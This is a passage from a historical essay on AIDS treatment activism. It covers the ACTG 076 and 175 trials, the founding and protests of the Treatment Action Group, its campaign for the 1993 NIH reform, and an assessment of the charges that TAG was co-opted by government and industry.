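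According to POZ's *Expecting the Worst*, the result also helped revive debate over mandatory HIV testing of mothers and newborns, because doctors could now do something for the baby. The Women's Caucus had reason to fear such proposals. Federal guidelines in 1995 recommended testing for all pregnant women but still required consent. The critics saw sooner than most that a trial could produce a valuable treatment and also help people who wanted to override the patient.

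The argument about placebos changed after 1994. *Pregnant Women, HIV, and Clinical Research to Prevent Perinatal Transmission* (Rodriguez, 2022) explains that the AZT treatment soon became standard in the United States but cost too much for poorer countries. American agencies therefore funded trials of cheaper treatments abroad, and some of these used placebos. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* warned the US health secretary that as many as 1,002 babies would die unnecessarily in nine such trials.

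The placebo in 076 is far easier to defend than those in the later trials, because ACT UP's critics in 1991 could not point to a treatment known to protect babies, as the consumer group Public Citizen later could. Even the later trials had defenders. In Thailand, a few weeks of AZT at the end of pregnancy, a much simpler course than the one in 076, cut transmission from 18.6 to 9.2 per cent, according to the Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*. That meant treating about 11 women for each infection prevented.

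### ACTG 175 and the case for combining drugs

ACTG 175 compared treating HIV with one drug and with two, a choice that affected far more patients. HIV can mutate to resist one drug, but resistance to two at once should be less likely. Harrington recalls in Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20 Part II* that a Burroughs Wellcome virologist had told him and Staley as early as 1989 that the future lay in combining drugs.

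ACTG 175 enrolled 2,467 adults with CD4 counts between 200 and 500. Everyone got at least one active drug: AZT alone, ddI alone, AZT with ddI, or AZT with ddC. The researchers recorded that a patient had got worse if the patient's CD4 count fell by half, or if the patient developed AIDS or died.

The New England Journal of Medicine published the results of ACTG 175 in 1996. On AZT alone, for years the usual first treatment, 32 per cent of patients got worse, compared with 22 per cent on ddI alone, 20 per cent on AZT with ddC and 18 per cent on AZT with ddI. Part of the benefit over AZT alone was in CD4 counts, which are only a surrogate marker, but patients who took ddI, with or without AZT, were also less likely to die.

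Harrington did not explain in his speech why activists wanted to stop ACTG 175. One plausible reason is that the trial would use a great deal of public money to test AZT and its close relatives when patients needed new kinds of drugs. Harrington would have had trouble dismissing that argument, because he had made it himself when he wrote that the ACTG had "managed only to test old drugs inefficiently and new drugs not at all".

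Another possible reason is that many patients already believed in combinations and would have seen AZT alone as a poor option. In a study of only 56 people reported in 1990, AZT with ddC had raised CD4 counts sharply. By late 1991, according to one estimate, as many as 10,000 people were taking ddC made in underground laboratories.

But the evidence did not yet support that belief. In 1993 a larger trial, ACTG 155, found that 39 per cent of patients on AZT with ddC became seriously ill or died, compared with 42 per cent on AZT alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those patients had more advanced disease than the people in ACTG 175. Without a group taking AZT alone, ACTG 175 could not have shown that starting earlier with a different treatment made a difference.

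### What was reasonable to think in 1991?

Harrington judged the critics of 076 by a result that nobody had in 1991. It was reasonable then to say that the safety data were thin and that the trial offered the mother little benefit. The FDA's advisers had said much the same about the data and responded by asking for a better trial.

The demand to "Stop 076!" was much harder to defend, even then. About one in four babies of infected mothers caught the virus, and doctors knew of no drug that could prevent this. Cancelling the trial would have left pregnant women with HIV facing the same risk of infecting their babies, and it would not have opened any places for women in other trials.

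Success for the protesters would also have done harm, because each year's delay in discovering the treatment would have led to hundreds more infected children in the United States alone. If all 7,000 infected mothers a year had received the treatment and benefited as much as the women in the trial, it would have prevented about 1,200 infections annually. With the smaller fall in transmission seen in ordinary practice, from 19 to 8 per cent, it would have prevented about 770. Harrington exaggerated, though, when he said that the discovery would "never" have happened, because other researchers would very likely have tested AZT in pregnancy eventually.

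T+D's members had once opposed placebos with the same certainty. Eigo originally saw no need for them in any trial, but by 1991 he accepted them where a short trial could answer an important question.

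## How was the Treatment Action Group formed, and what did it do first?

Staley had already created a group they could join. In July 1991 he registered the name Treatment Action Guerrillas, opened a bank account and wrote a mission statement. The group needed a board, so he recruited Derek Link, who lived across the street, and Garance Franke-Ruta.

The Guerrillas looked like one more affinity group to other members of ACT UP, though they had their own bank account instead of using ACT UP's, as affinity groups normally did. In *Flying the Coop*, an interview for Treatment Action Group's newsletter, Staley said he had set up the separate organisation "surreptitiously" as a way for people to leave, but also that he had been "pretty explicit" about this from the start. He was probably more open with the people he hoped to take with him than with everyone else.

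### A condom on a senator's house

Staley wanted a spectacular first protest and chose Jesse Helms as its target. Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, fought AIDS funding and safe-sex education and was behind the law that kept foreigners with HIV out of the United States. On 5 September 1991, seven activists drove a rented truck to his empty house in Arlington, Virginia. Staley and another man climbed onto the roof, and the group inflated a giant condom bearing the words "Helms is deadlier than a virus" over the front of the house.

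A company in California had made the condom for $3,500, believing it was for a party on Long Island. HuffPost's *Condomizing Jesse Helms*, written by the other man on the roof, says that the entertainment mogul David Geffen paid for most of it by giving Staley $3,000 in cash on a beach. The police arrested nobody but ticketed the activists for parking the truck facing the wrong way.

Local television stations across the country showed pictures of the protest. Staley thought Congress passed far fewer of Helms's AIDS amendments afterwards, though he admitted that nobody could measure the effect. His companion on the roof suspected that Helms's influence had already begun to fade. The protest did achieve its main purpose, which was to get the new group noticed.

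### The departure

*TAG at Ten*, the Treatment Action Group's timeline of its first decade, dates the break with ACT UP to 22 January 1992. Pobric (2021) also puts it in January. But David Barr, one of those who left, dates it to 1991, as does *Marked Man*, Kurth's (1998) profile of Harrington. The most likely explanation is that the group took six months to separate. It existed on paper in July 1991, and by September the Los Angeles Times' *Replica of Condom Put on Helms’ Roof* called Staley a member of Treatment Action Guerrillas, though the group's members were still in ACT UP.

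The walkout may not have happened on 22 January. Newsday also published the new group's first newspaper profile, "AIDS Hit Squad Seeks More Than Attention", that day. The timeline still uses the name "Guerillas" for the people who protested five days later.

Estimates of how many people left also vary. Harrington (2002) counts a dozen treatment activists. *How ACT UP Changed America* (2021), a review of Schulman's history, says "fewer than two dozen". A person could join TAG without leaving ACT UP, so the number of TAG's first members may differ from the number who quit ACT UP. Bob Rafsky belonged to both groups in February 1992. As late as 1993, many TAG members took part in an ACT UP affinity group called the Marys, which carried the activist Tim Bailey's body to the Capitol in protest.

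Only a small share of ACT UP's members left, but they took much of T+D's expertise with them. Harrington, Staley, Barr, Link and Franke-Ruta joined TAG, as did the composer Chris DeBlasio and Gregg Gonsalves, who later became its specialist in basic science. Marvin Shulman, ACT UP's treasurer at the time of the Helms protest, had lent his country house for a rehearsal with the condom, and TAG later met in his Manhattan loft.

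### Members, staff and a board

In *Community Rx*, Barr recalls that TAG at first worked much as T+D had. It had no paid staff, met every Tuesday night, and set priorities by a vote of its members. Newcomers learned by attending, volunteering for a project and working with someone more experienced. People often contrast ACT UP's open meetings with TAG's invitation-only membership, but Barr describes a looser arrangement. Still, TAG's early meetings were in Charlie Franchino's apartment on Downing Street, where a stranger was less likely to wander in than at ACT UP's Monday meeting.

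Because TAG had a narrower membership, it did not have to persuade hundreds of people with other priorities. Its members met Fauci at least four times between September and December 1992 to discuss reform of AIDS research. If ACT UP had imposed a six-month moratorium on such meetings, its Treatment and Data Committee (T+D) could not have run the same campaign without defying ACT UP's members.

TAG also lost its accountability to the ACT UP members whose anger had helped get its negotiators into talks, and it no longer had protesters of its own to call on when those talks failed.

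TAG moved from volunteers to paid staff after the split. In the spring of 1993 it received its first large grants, which let Harrington and Gonsalves work full time. Barr argued that the work had become too specialised for volunteers, and that those doing most of it needed the authority to make decisions. He thought TAG's report on federal research and the law that followed had "required full-time staff".

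The dates only partly support him. TAG published the report in July 1992, months before it could pay either author, and the Senate had passed the bill by the time the grants arrived, so paid staff could help only with the later stages. In February 1997 TAG's board decided to move away from a membership structure, a change Barr says the members voted for. TAG therefore produced its best-known early work while it was still largely a group of voting volunteers, though a handful of people were already doing most of the work.

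Barr acknowledges that after the change, meetings turned into reports on what the staff had done, and members stopped coming because they no longer felt useful. TAG lost its means of training new activists and replacing those who became too ill to continue, along with the companionship that had helped keep frightened and sick people going. Barr also saw "increasing elitism" among the few whose job was now to attend meetings with government and industry.

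He blames this only partly on the staff structure. He writes that the old system had never brought in activists from all the communities with HIV, because people in poorer communities often had to deal with housing and health care before they could think about clinical research. By his account, TAG inherited T+D's narrow range of members, and its staff structure made that harder for outsiders to correct.

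### Chained to trucks

In its 1992 mission statement, TAG said that its members met with researchers, companies and officials, and would also "resort when necessary to acts of civil disobedience".

They resorted to it five days after the split. The drug company Astra sold foscarnet for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an infection that can blind people with AIDS. The Pink Sheet estimated that a year's treatment cost about $22,000, compared with roughly $8,000 for the older drug ganciclovir. Astra said it would not consider changing the price until the drug's label included the results of a recent trial.

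On 27 January 1992 eight members of TAG chained themselves to trucks at the entrance to Astra's site in Westborough, Massachusetts. They used pipes to lock themselves underneath, a technique Staley had learned from a Greenpeace activist. The television programme 60 Minutes covered the protest and interviewed Staley, and the local police threatened to sue the programme for knowing about the plan beforehand. The publicity did not clearly bring down the price of Astra's drug foscarnet, which POZ's *The High Cost of Living* lists among the drugs whose prices activists challenged "with mixed results".

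TAG also held protests against Daiichi, which it accused of being too slow to develop a drug for Kaposi's sarcoma, an AIDS-related cancer. It also targeted Hoffmann-La Roche, which had refused to give patients wide access to ddC before it was licensed. On the day of the Astra protest, federal investigators acting on a tip from Roche seized underground ddC from buyers' clubs, which supplied patients with unlicensed drugs. The FDA then found that the underground product contained anywhere from none to twice the supposed dose. TAG could reasonably blame Roche for leaving people to rely on such a product, but the safety concern was genuine.

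TAG and ACT UP continued to protest against Roche together after the split. In January 1993, members of both groups disrupted a meeting between Roche and activists. On 9 February they chained themselves to gates and trucks at Roche's site in Nutley, New Jersey. The Pharma Letter's *Roche Under Fire from AIDS Activist Groups* (1993) credited the demonstration to ACT UP alone and reported that the protesters demanded access to two experimental drugs within 30 days. Roche answered that it first needed "reasonable assurance" that the drugs would do no harm and were likely to work. One of them, which targeted an HIV protein called tat, had failed by June. Its failure shows how weak the case for a new drug could be when activists demanded it, though it doesn't settle whether dying people should have been free to try it.

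Staley dated his own change of mind to the Astra protest. He recalled that as the police pulled them out from under the trucks, many protesters said they were finished with civil disobedience. Newspapers and television would still cover a good stunt, but viewers now thought "Oh, it's another AIDS demonstration" and did not stop to learn what it was about. According to HuffPost, some national journalists had also grown tired of AIDS protests and felt manipulated by them.

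Harrington went further, telling Kurth that TAG's demonstrations "got no coverage, and they changed no policies". He was wrong about the coverage, since by Staley's account national morning programmes showed the Roche protest live. Staley's explanation is more convincing because it allows for a protest that is televised but informs no one.

Staley and Harrington also had less need of protests. Staley said no door was closed to TAG any more, and Harrington asked, "Why do a demo when you can do a phone call?" But ACT UP's mass protests had won this access, and TAG benefited from it in 1992 without organising anything on that scale. TAG never stopped demonstrating entirely, and in 1997 it protested against the American Heart Association's lobbying on how the NIH divided its money between diseases.

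### Two boxes of abstracts

TAG put most of its effort in 1992 into a study of government research. In *AIDS Research at the NIH*, Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) asked what good faster approval did if it merely replaced AZT with "other mediocre, toxic, expensive" drugs of the same kind. They noted that the ACTG, on which activists had concentrated, accounted for only an eighth of the NIH's spending on AIDS, and it could not test a cure until someone had discovered one.

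Derek Link proposed the project. On 25 February he, Gonsalves and Harrington met the deputy director of the Office of AIDS Research, a small NIH office that was supposed to coordinate work on the disease. The office gave them a 750-page list of the 2,625 NIH awards to outside researchers in the 1991 financial year, along with two boxes of abstracts. The list and the abstracts came from different databases and did not quite match, so they checked the abstracts against the list by hand. They also collected budget records going back to 1982, a draft of the NIH's strategic plan and information from the person in charge of AIDS work at each institute. Most of these people replied promptly.

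Fauci ran both the Office of AIDS Research and his own institute, so his staff supplied much of the evidence for a report that warmly thanked them and recommended taking the office away from him.

The NIH had already commissioned an outside review from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The institute began the review in 1989 and published it in 1991. In his foreword to TAG's report, Larry Kramer complained that the review had dealt only with broad structure and had not examined the programmes themselves. In *Basic Research on HIV Infection* (1993), a follow-up by Gonsalves, TAG said that nobody had previously looked at the whole range of AIDS work the NIH paid for.

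Abstracts describe what researchers plan to do but don't show whether they do it well. Gonsalves and Harrington admitted this limit of reading abstracts and called their conclusions preliminary. Their method was better suited to showing how the NIH divided its money than to judging the science.

### $800 million and no common plan

The NIH spent about $800 million on AIDS in the 1991 financial year, roughly a tenth of its budget. Eighteen institutes, centres and divisions each ran their own programmes. Fauci's institute spent 53 per cent of the money and the National Cancer Institute another 20 per cent.

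The Office of AIDS Research could suggest how much each institute should spend on AIDS but could not enforce it, and two of the smaller institutes refused. Six institutes ran clinical trials through separate networks that had little or no contact with one another. These networks sometimes duplicated work but more often left gaps. The NIH had a draft strategic plan, but the authors found that it only listed existing programmes. It described some tiny projects at length and covered the large effort on opportunistic infections in a sentence or two.

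They also traced how the budget shrank on its way to Congress. For 1993, the institute directors had asked for $1.33 billion. Fauci cut the request to $1.2 billion, a health official above the NIH cut nearly $200 million more, and the health department removed about another $120 million. By the time it left the White House, the request was $873 million, up 3.8 per cent from the year before, while officials expected research costs to rise by 5.1 per cent.

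They mainly recommended giving the Office of AIDS Research power to move money between institutes. They argued that if it got that power, its director should no longer also run an institute, because it would be unfair for one institute's director to take money from the others. The report was not especially hostile to Fauci, and said the existing system benefited from having him in both jobs because he at least controlled half the money.

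Other recommendations would have cost far more. The authors wanted Congress to double the whole NIH budget to $16 billion and spend $1.6 billion of it on AIDS. They called for more research into how HIV destroys the immune system, and for patients and activists to help oversee laboratory science. They also wanted drug companies to pay for studies of drugs already on sale, complaining that the NIH was letting companies develop their products "at public expense".

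Harrington and Gonsalves presented the report at the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam in July 1992, and the New York Times put it on its front page. Two days earlier Harrington had debated Fauci on American television, but in his conference speech he showed slides of HIV-infected cells from his own lymph node, which Fauci had biopsied. Harrington was publicly criticising how AIDS research was managed while taking part in research that Fauci was helping to conduct.

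### Winning over scientists and Congress

TAG began looking for support among AIDS researchers that summer. Its members also met the NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, and the institute directors, but Harrington recalled that the directors generally opposed any plan that would subject them to oversight. After Bill Clinton won the presidential election in November, TAG took its proposals to Congress. It met the staff of Representative Henry Waxman, who had questioned the price of AZT in 1989, and then Senator Edward Kennedy's staff.

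The two Democrats were already planning a bill to renew the NIH's legal authority. An earlier attempt had stalled because conservatives objected to research using fetal tissue. Adding TAG's proposals to the bill saved TAG from having to get a separate AIDS law through Congress.

Staley said that ACT UP had largely ignored Congress and had built few coalitions. TAG was almost unknown in Washington, so it began meeting regularly with better-known organisations in the boardroom of amfAR, an AIDS research charity. Together they recruited scientists to support the bill. Mathilde Krim of amfAR, Art Ammann of the Pediatric AIDS Foundation and the AIDS researcher David Ho backed it at a House hearing on 3 February 1993. Harrington thought Ho was taking a risk because the NIH might retaliate against him. The allies then organised a letter-writing campaign by AIDS researchers across the country.

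According to Harrington, the institute directors held an emergency meeting after Kennedy introduced the bill and asked Healy to propose a one-year study, which would effectively have killed the reform. She passed their letter to the new health secretary, Donna Shalala, without endorsing it. "The Institute directors wanted me to walk the plank on this," Healy told Harrington. Shalala supported the bill.

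Three representatives of scientific societies testified against the reform. Harrington said that certain institute directors had arranged this opposition. Staley recalled that Fauci "fought it hard" and sought help from Republicans. Both accounts come from the winning side and describe the directors' manoeuvres more than their reasons. Some scientists with no institute to protect also objected. Harold Varmus, a Nobel Prize-winning cancer researcher, opposed the reform that spring. Harrington says Varmus changed his position after Clinton chose him to run the NIH and he saw how poorly the agency coordinated AIDS research.

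Republicans on the House committee tried to remove the most important part of the plan, the office's power over the budget, and failed by one vote. The Senate passed its version by 93 votes to 4 on 17 February, eight days after the protest at Nutley. Harrington and Gonsalves followed the debate from Kennedy's office. The House passed the bill by 290 to 130 in May, and Clinton signed it on 10 June.

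Before voting on the bill that became TAG's first big legislative success, the Senate added an amendment by the Republican Don Nickles that barred immigrants with HIV. Harrington called this "horrible to watch". TAG had introduced itself with a protest against Helms, the senator behind that policy. The bar on foreigners with HIV lasted until 2010, according to The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered*.

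### What the reform changed

The NIH Revitalization Act gave the Office of AIDS Research a full-time director and made it responsible for planning and evaluating AIDS work across the NIH. The office would write a strategic plan every year, draw up a single AIDS budget and distribute the money among the institutes. It could also move AIDS funds between institutes and keep some for emergencies.

Fauci stayed in charge of his institute but no longer ran the office. In February 1994 Varmus asked William Paul, an immunologist, to become the office's first full-time director. The other institute directors lost some of their control over AIDS spending.

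TAG risked its access to officials by pressing for this. Harrington had joined the ACTG committee on anti-HIV drugs in February 1992, and Fauci's institute ran the ACTG. When TAG published the report that July, Clinton had not yet won the election, and TAG had no guarantee of powerful allies in Washington. TAG kept its access. Its members had a "tense" dinner with Fauci in April 1994, and two years later Gonsalves confronted him at a conference over a cancelled research contract, but in 2000 TAG gave Fauci one of its annual awards.

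The office's new powers were less secure. In July 1995 a House committee eliminated its separate budget line, though a compromise the following year left the office better off than TAG had expected. Spending on AIDS research rose to $1.4 billion in the 1996 fiscal year, according to the NIH (1996). That was still below the $1.6 billion TAG had wanted four years earlier.

The reform probably had little to do with the drug combinations that began saving large numbers of lives in 1996. Those combinations relied on protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme HIV needs to reproduce, and companies were testing early versions in patients before Congress acted. TAG emphasized basic science because it might lead to later treatments, though TAG's own members might not live to use them.

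George Carter, who was still in ACT UP when Kurth interviewed him in 1998, complained that the reform did nothing about conflicts of interest between scientists and drug companies. He believed the resulting bias kept funding for alternative treatments to a token amount. He also objected that the reform didn't require researchers to test every drug in women. His first complaint was fair, because TAG had asked companies to pay for more research, which would not make scientists independent of them. Gonsalves and Harrington had asked the NIH to include more women in long-term studies and to investigate pelvic inflammatory disease, but those requests fell well short of the rule Carter wanted.

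A larger omission was access to medical care. Gonsalves and Harrington had written that treatment for everyone who needed it depended on "single-payor national health care", meaning government health insurance for all. Wolfe had made much the same point inside ACT UP. A better-organised NIH could do nothing about access to care.

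## What did the charge of co-optation claim, and how can it be tested?

By the middle of 1993 TAG had a new law to its credit and regular access to federal officials, but it had done little about who would pay for treatment. Some of the activists it had left behind thought it had been co-opted. An institution co-opts its critics when it weakens their opposition by giving them a place or some recognition instead of what they wanted. Complaints about TAG also covered its members' race and class, its closed meetings, its motives, its income and its manners. Each complaint needs different evidence, and several could be true of a group that never favoured a company or an agency.

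### What sociologists mean by co-optation

The idea of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the rural South. He defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate gives outsiders public positions, such as seats on an advisory committee, but keeps the decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it yields real but unannounced influence to outsiders who are strong enough to hurt it.

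Selznick found both in Tennessee. Local farmers' associations helped carry out the agency's programmes but had little say in them. The agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau, which mostly spoke for better-off farmers, largely ran the agency's farm policy and gave it political protection in return. The agency took on its partners' views, changing at least as much as they did, and ended up at odds with other federal farm programmes, including one for poor farmers. Selznick's book inspired later scholars to study organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021).

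The Community Constituency Group would be a case of formal co-optation if its members, who sat on the ACTG's committees, only endorsed plans that researchers had already made. TAG's reform of the NIH is harder to fit into Selznick's scheme. Kurth called the new director of the Office of AIDS Research "TAG-picked". That is an exaggeration, since Varmus made the appointment, but TAG clearly had real influence. However, Congress imposed the reform over the institute directors' objections, while Selznick was writing about bargains that an organisation chooses to make.

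William Gamson, another sociologist, offered a definition that is easier to apply. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. He also asked whether the people it acted for, its "beneficiary", gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. Together, the two answers give four possible outcomes.

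| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

In this scheme co-optation is acceptance without advantages, so identifying it doesn't require knowing why an institution accepted a group. But the outcome depends on whom the group was acting for, which matters a great deal for TAG. It also depends on cause and effect, and *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) identifies the main difficulty in this field as showing that a movement caused the changes that followed it. One of Gamson's critics added that a group's success may depend on what happens to other groups. TAG is an example, because ACT UP's demonstrations had won much of the access that TAG used.

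In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson describe co-opted critics as working with an institution, gaining nothing from it, and losing both their appearance of independence and their influence. But Holdo and Bengtsson argue that institutions sometimes do better to leave their critics independent, because an outside group's support makes the institution look more legitimate. If this is right, TAG's appearance of independence is only weak evidence against the charge of co-optation, because a drug company would gain more from the approval of people who had once chained themselves to trucks than from the approval of a group it visibly controlled.

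ACT UP's members had worried about co-optation before TAG existed. The London Review of Books describes a "great fear" of it, strong enough that Gran Fury, the artists' collective behind many of the group's posters, disbanded rather than face exhaustion or compromise. Pressure groups normally give political support to an official who accepts their demands. ACT UP instead moved on to another official and asked for matching concessions, a habit that protected it from co-optation.

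### Who belonged to TAG

Two of TAG's critics were men of colour who had worked closely with treatment activists. Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, a Black Puerto Rican born in New York, cared about access to health care. TAG invited him to join, and according to Schneps Media he found it "unfriendly". Moisés Agosto-Rosario, who had looked up to T+D's leaders, concluded that they were "not really that much into" working on access to care in poor communities. Both men were speaking to Schulman's oral history project, which began in 2001, about a decade or more after the events they described.

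One can test the claim that TAG was unrepresentative by comparing its members with the people who had AIDS, and its agenda with what those people needed. The comparison of members supports the claim. Smith wrote in *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, an article in the March 1993 issue of the socialist magazine Against the Current, that people of colour made up two thirds of New York City's AIDS cases. T+D's members had been largely white gay men, and TAG drew its members from T+D. The invitation to Vázquez-Pacheco suggests that TAG was not keeping people of colour out on purpose, but it would have needed to do more than invite them.

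Barr has conceded much of this. Schulman, who was no ally of TAG, has offered a partial defence. "Demographics determined access," she wrote, "and access determined the playbook." Officials in the 1980s would talk to white men, so ACT UP sent them. That explains ACT UP's choice of negotiators in 1988 better than it explains TAG's in 1992, because by then Harrington and Staley had access to officials and could have brought other people with them.

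ACT UP was not very representative either. In Schulman's (2004) *Interview of Larry Kramer*, Kramer described its members as "mostly white and privileged". Smith reported that organisations led by people of colour found ACT UP elitist, racist and hard to work with. ACT UP's organisers did not join the 50,000 Haitian activists who marched across the Brooklyn Bridge to protest immigration rules that discriminated against them.

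TAG's unrepresentative membership does not show that it was co-opted, since an unrepresentative group can still fight a drug company, but it helps explain what TAG left off its agenda. The people who made up most of the city's cases had little part in deciding what TAG would work on, and Agosto-Rosario thought TAG's leaders neglected access to care.

### Nobody could overrule it

Smith also wrote that some "wealthy and influential" members had recently left ACT UP for an "invitation-only group" working on drug research. She did not name the group, but the description fits TAG and no other group that left ACT UP at the time. Five years later George Carter, still in ACT UP, made a similar complaint to Kurth. He said that TAG "has no community presence" and that it worked in a "backroom-type way".

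Carter would have been wrong if patients or activists outside TAG could have removed its leaders or changed its priorities, but they could not. After TAG gave up its membership structure in 1997, only its board had formal authority over its staff. The board included the media executives Barry Diller and David Geffen, Mathilde Krim of amfAR and the AIDS researcher David Ho. TAG wanted more outside scrutiny of AIDS science, but with Ho on its board, it answered in part to one of the field's leading scientists.

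Harrington replied that accountability had taken too much time. He told Kurth that before the split he and his allies were "spending so much time defending ourselves" that they could not get on with treatment research. TAG did publish its reports so that anyone who disagreed could say so. This helped keep TAG accurate but gave nobody else a say in what it studied.

ACT UP's Monday meeting was an imperfect alternative, since it answered only to the people who attended. Smith's example of activists escaping democratic control came from the campaign over the definition of AIDS, which Wolfe had helped to lead. Some members, both white and of colour, objected to a planned protest that they thought was racist. The planners then declared themselves an affinity group, which ended the debate. Smith thought affinity groups in general let people bypass the membership. If so, TAG had taken a familiar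 ACT UP practice much further.

TAG's defenders could also claim that closed groups get more done. Gamson found that centralised, bureaucratic groups without factions succeeded more often than others. But Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success. Several other scholars who reanalysed the data agreed with Gamson, at least about the harm factions do. Their findings modestly support the decision to leave a divided ACT UP, but don't prove that TAG had to be as closed as it was.

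### Drugs for themselves

Maxine Wolfe thought TAG's members were self-serving and had betrayed what ACT UP stood for by separating medicine from politics. They were self-serving in the sense that many of them had HIV and wanted drugs that would keep them alive, but so did other people in ACT UP. Schulman told Cohen, in *Lessons From a New History of ACT UP*, that ACT UP was "a constituency movement, not a solidarity movement", whose demands came from what its members needed. Women with HIV who campaigned for disability benefits were also asking for something they needed.

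Wolfe's accusation is therefore worth testing only in a narrower form. It could mean that TAG's members got drugs that were unavailable to other patients, or that they lost interest in other people's needs once they had met their own.

Agosto-Rosario recalled that T+D's leaders could get promising treatments early, which supports the first version. But this is one man's impression of a time before TAG existed.

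The second version of the charge does not fit the work these people did. The parallel track that T+D promoted got ddI to thousands of strangers. TAG's leaders defended ACTG 076, a trial in pregnant women that could not help gay men with AIDS. They also spent much of 1992 on laboratory science that might not produce a drug in their lifetimes. Their record is weaker on needs outside research, such as insurance.

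Harrington's own illness seems to have made him more demanding about evidence. He told Kurth that for a while after testing positive in 1990 he still believed there must be a cure somewhere, and that activists only had to "shake it loose from the federal bureaucracy". He began to reconsider when he faced putting toxic drugs into his own body. "You can't shout a cure out of the test tube," he said. Someone who has to take a drug has good reason to ask whether it works, and on that question Harrington's interests differed from the manufacturer's.

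People outside TAG also had personal access to officials. Kramer never forgave the people who left ACT UP, and told Schulman in 2003 that he and Harrington had not spoken for years. He had once called Fauci a murderer, but by then he counted Fauci among his closest friends. Some years earlier, Fauci had noticed that Kramer looked ill, and Kramer was treated at the NIH's hospital with an experimental drug for hepatitis B. When the drug stopped working, a doctor there suggested that he might be eligible for a liver transplant. Kramer insisted that he got the liver because a new trial needed patients and not "because I was Larry Kramer". That may well be true, but very few patients had Fauci taking a personal interest in their health.

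### Half a million dollars

The most damaging accusation was about money. In June 1995 ACT UP Philadelphia, a separate chapter, invited the public to a meeting on what it called a research crisis. The Office of AIDS Research had appointed a panel of experts to set research priorities. Davids posted the chapter's notice, *ACT UP Educates* (1995), to an online discussion group about AIDS. The notice described the panel as the "usual old boy researchers" and "drug company hacks", with "the drug-company sponsored Treatment Action Group" representing the community.

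Carlton Hogan, a long-standing AIDS activist, replied three days later. He worked at the University of Minnesota, in the statistical centre for a network of community-based AIDS trials. He called the idea that TAG had sold out "ludicrous". He did not deny that TAG had taken some industry money, but asked which of the big activist groups had not. He said Project Inform, the San Francisco treatment group, had a great deal of it. He also seemed to remember ACT UP New York taking some from Burroughs Wellcome, though he gave no date or amount. Hogan thought the main question was whether the donors had changed "the content or tone" of TAG's criticism.

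He thought ACT UP Philadelphia was right about the panel. Officials had put it together "very quickly, very silently", he wrote, with almost no input from the community. But he did not see why anyone had to attack TAG to make that point.

Kurth reported in February 1998 that TAG had an annual budget of half a million dollars, half of it (about $250,000) from drug-company grants. TAG had five full-time staff, two consultants, some 50 volunteers and no office. Whatever it did with the companies' money, TAG was seriously dependent on it, because it had little to cut besides staff and would have struggled to keep them if the companies had stopped paying.

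The figures are limited evidence because they date from six years after the split, and TAG had no paid staff when it wrote its report on the NIH in 1992. Kurth also did not name the companies, so readers cannot tell from his figures whether TAG was gentler with those that paid.

Signs of influence would include TAG softening its criticism of a company after receiving a grant, attacking only companies that gave it nothing, or dropping the subjects that cost companies most, such as prices. Taking positions that cost its donors money would be evidence against it, and Hogan gave an example. He wrote that in the recent argument over how much evidence the FDA should require for protease inhibitors, TAG had opposed a shortcut that would have saved companies "many millions", and had infuriated Roche, Merck and Abbott.

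The evidence about prices is more limited. TAG protested against the price of Astra's foscarnet in January 1992, more than a year before it received its first large grants. Schulman says that no HIV drug became cheaper after the AZT cut of 1989. If TAG later lost interest in prices, industry money is one possible reason, but its members had also stopped believing that demonstrations worked. ACT UP did not win another price cut either.

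A company may influence a group it funds without asking for anything. People who get half their budget from industry can work out for themselves which campaigns would be unwise to start, and a campaign that never started leaves no evidence. Carter complained that the NIH reform ignored scientists' financial ties to drug companies, which is the sort of omission one would expect from a group with that funding. But TAG drew up its proposals before it had any large grants, so money doesn't explain this omission well.

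Many AIDS organisations took industry money. Three national groups took it from Burroughs Wellcome and would not join the 1989 call for cheaper AZT, which makes them a more suspicious case than TAG. Neither Carter nor ACT UP Philadelphia pointed to anything comparable in TAG's record.

ACT UP judged other groups' funding by a standard that hardly any organisation with paid staff could have met. Smith reported that its activists harshly criticised organisations run by and for people of colour with HIV for taking government funds, even though those organisations were providing health services that had not existed before.

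### Lunch with the executives

In explaining what went wrong, Schulman told Cohen that there was a "mutual identification" between activists and the drug companies when they sat down to lunches the companies had catered. Kramer had been at Yale with the president of Bristol-Myers, Staley had worked for J.P. Morgan and Harrington had gone to Harvard. People from similar backgrounds who keep meeting may come to find each other's positions reasonable, so Schulman's explanation does not require anyone to have taken a bribe.

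Her examples show that the men in TAG and the people they met were alike before the meetings. The meetings therefore cannot have caused the likeness, which probably helped the men get the meetings. To show that TAG became more like the people it met, one would need evidence that its members later changed their views toward those of their hosts.

Some TAG members did change their minds. Staley came to accept the placebo trial of AZT and later lost faith in demonstrations. Harrington had lobbied for faster drug approval, but came to call it "deregulation with an activist face". This change moved him away from the companies, which wanted early approval, and towards the researchers and statisticians he had been meeting since 1989. If TAG came to resemble either group, it was probably the scientists. Kramer remembered being delighted when, during a break in a meeting at Bristol-Myers, a company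 man in the men's room asked him whether it was "Doctor Harrington".

Hogan's testimony is useful against the claim that TAG did what companies told it to, but much less useful for deciding whether TAG had come to see things as researchers did. He worked for a research network and praised TAG because it had "held the line for good science", which is what someone in his job would want it to do.

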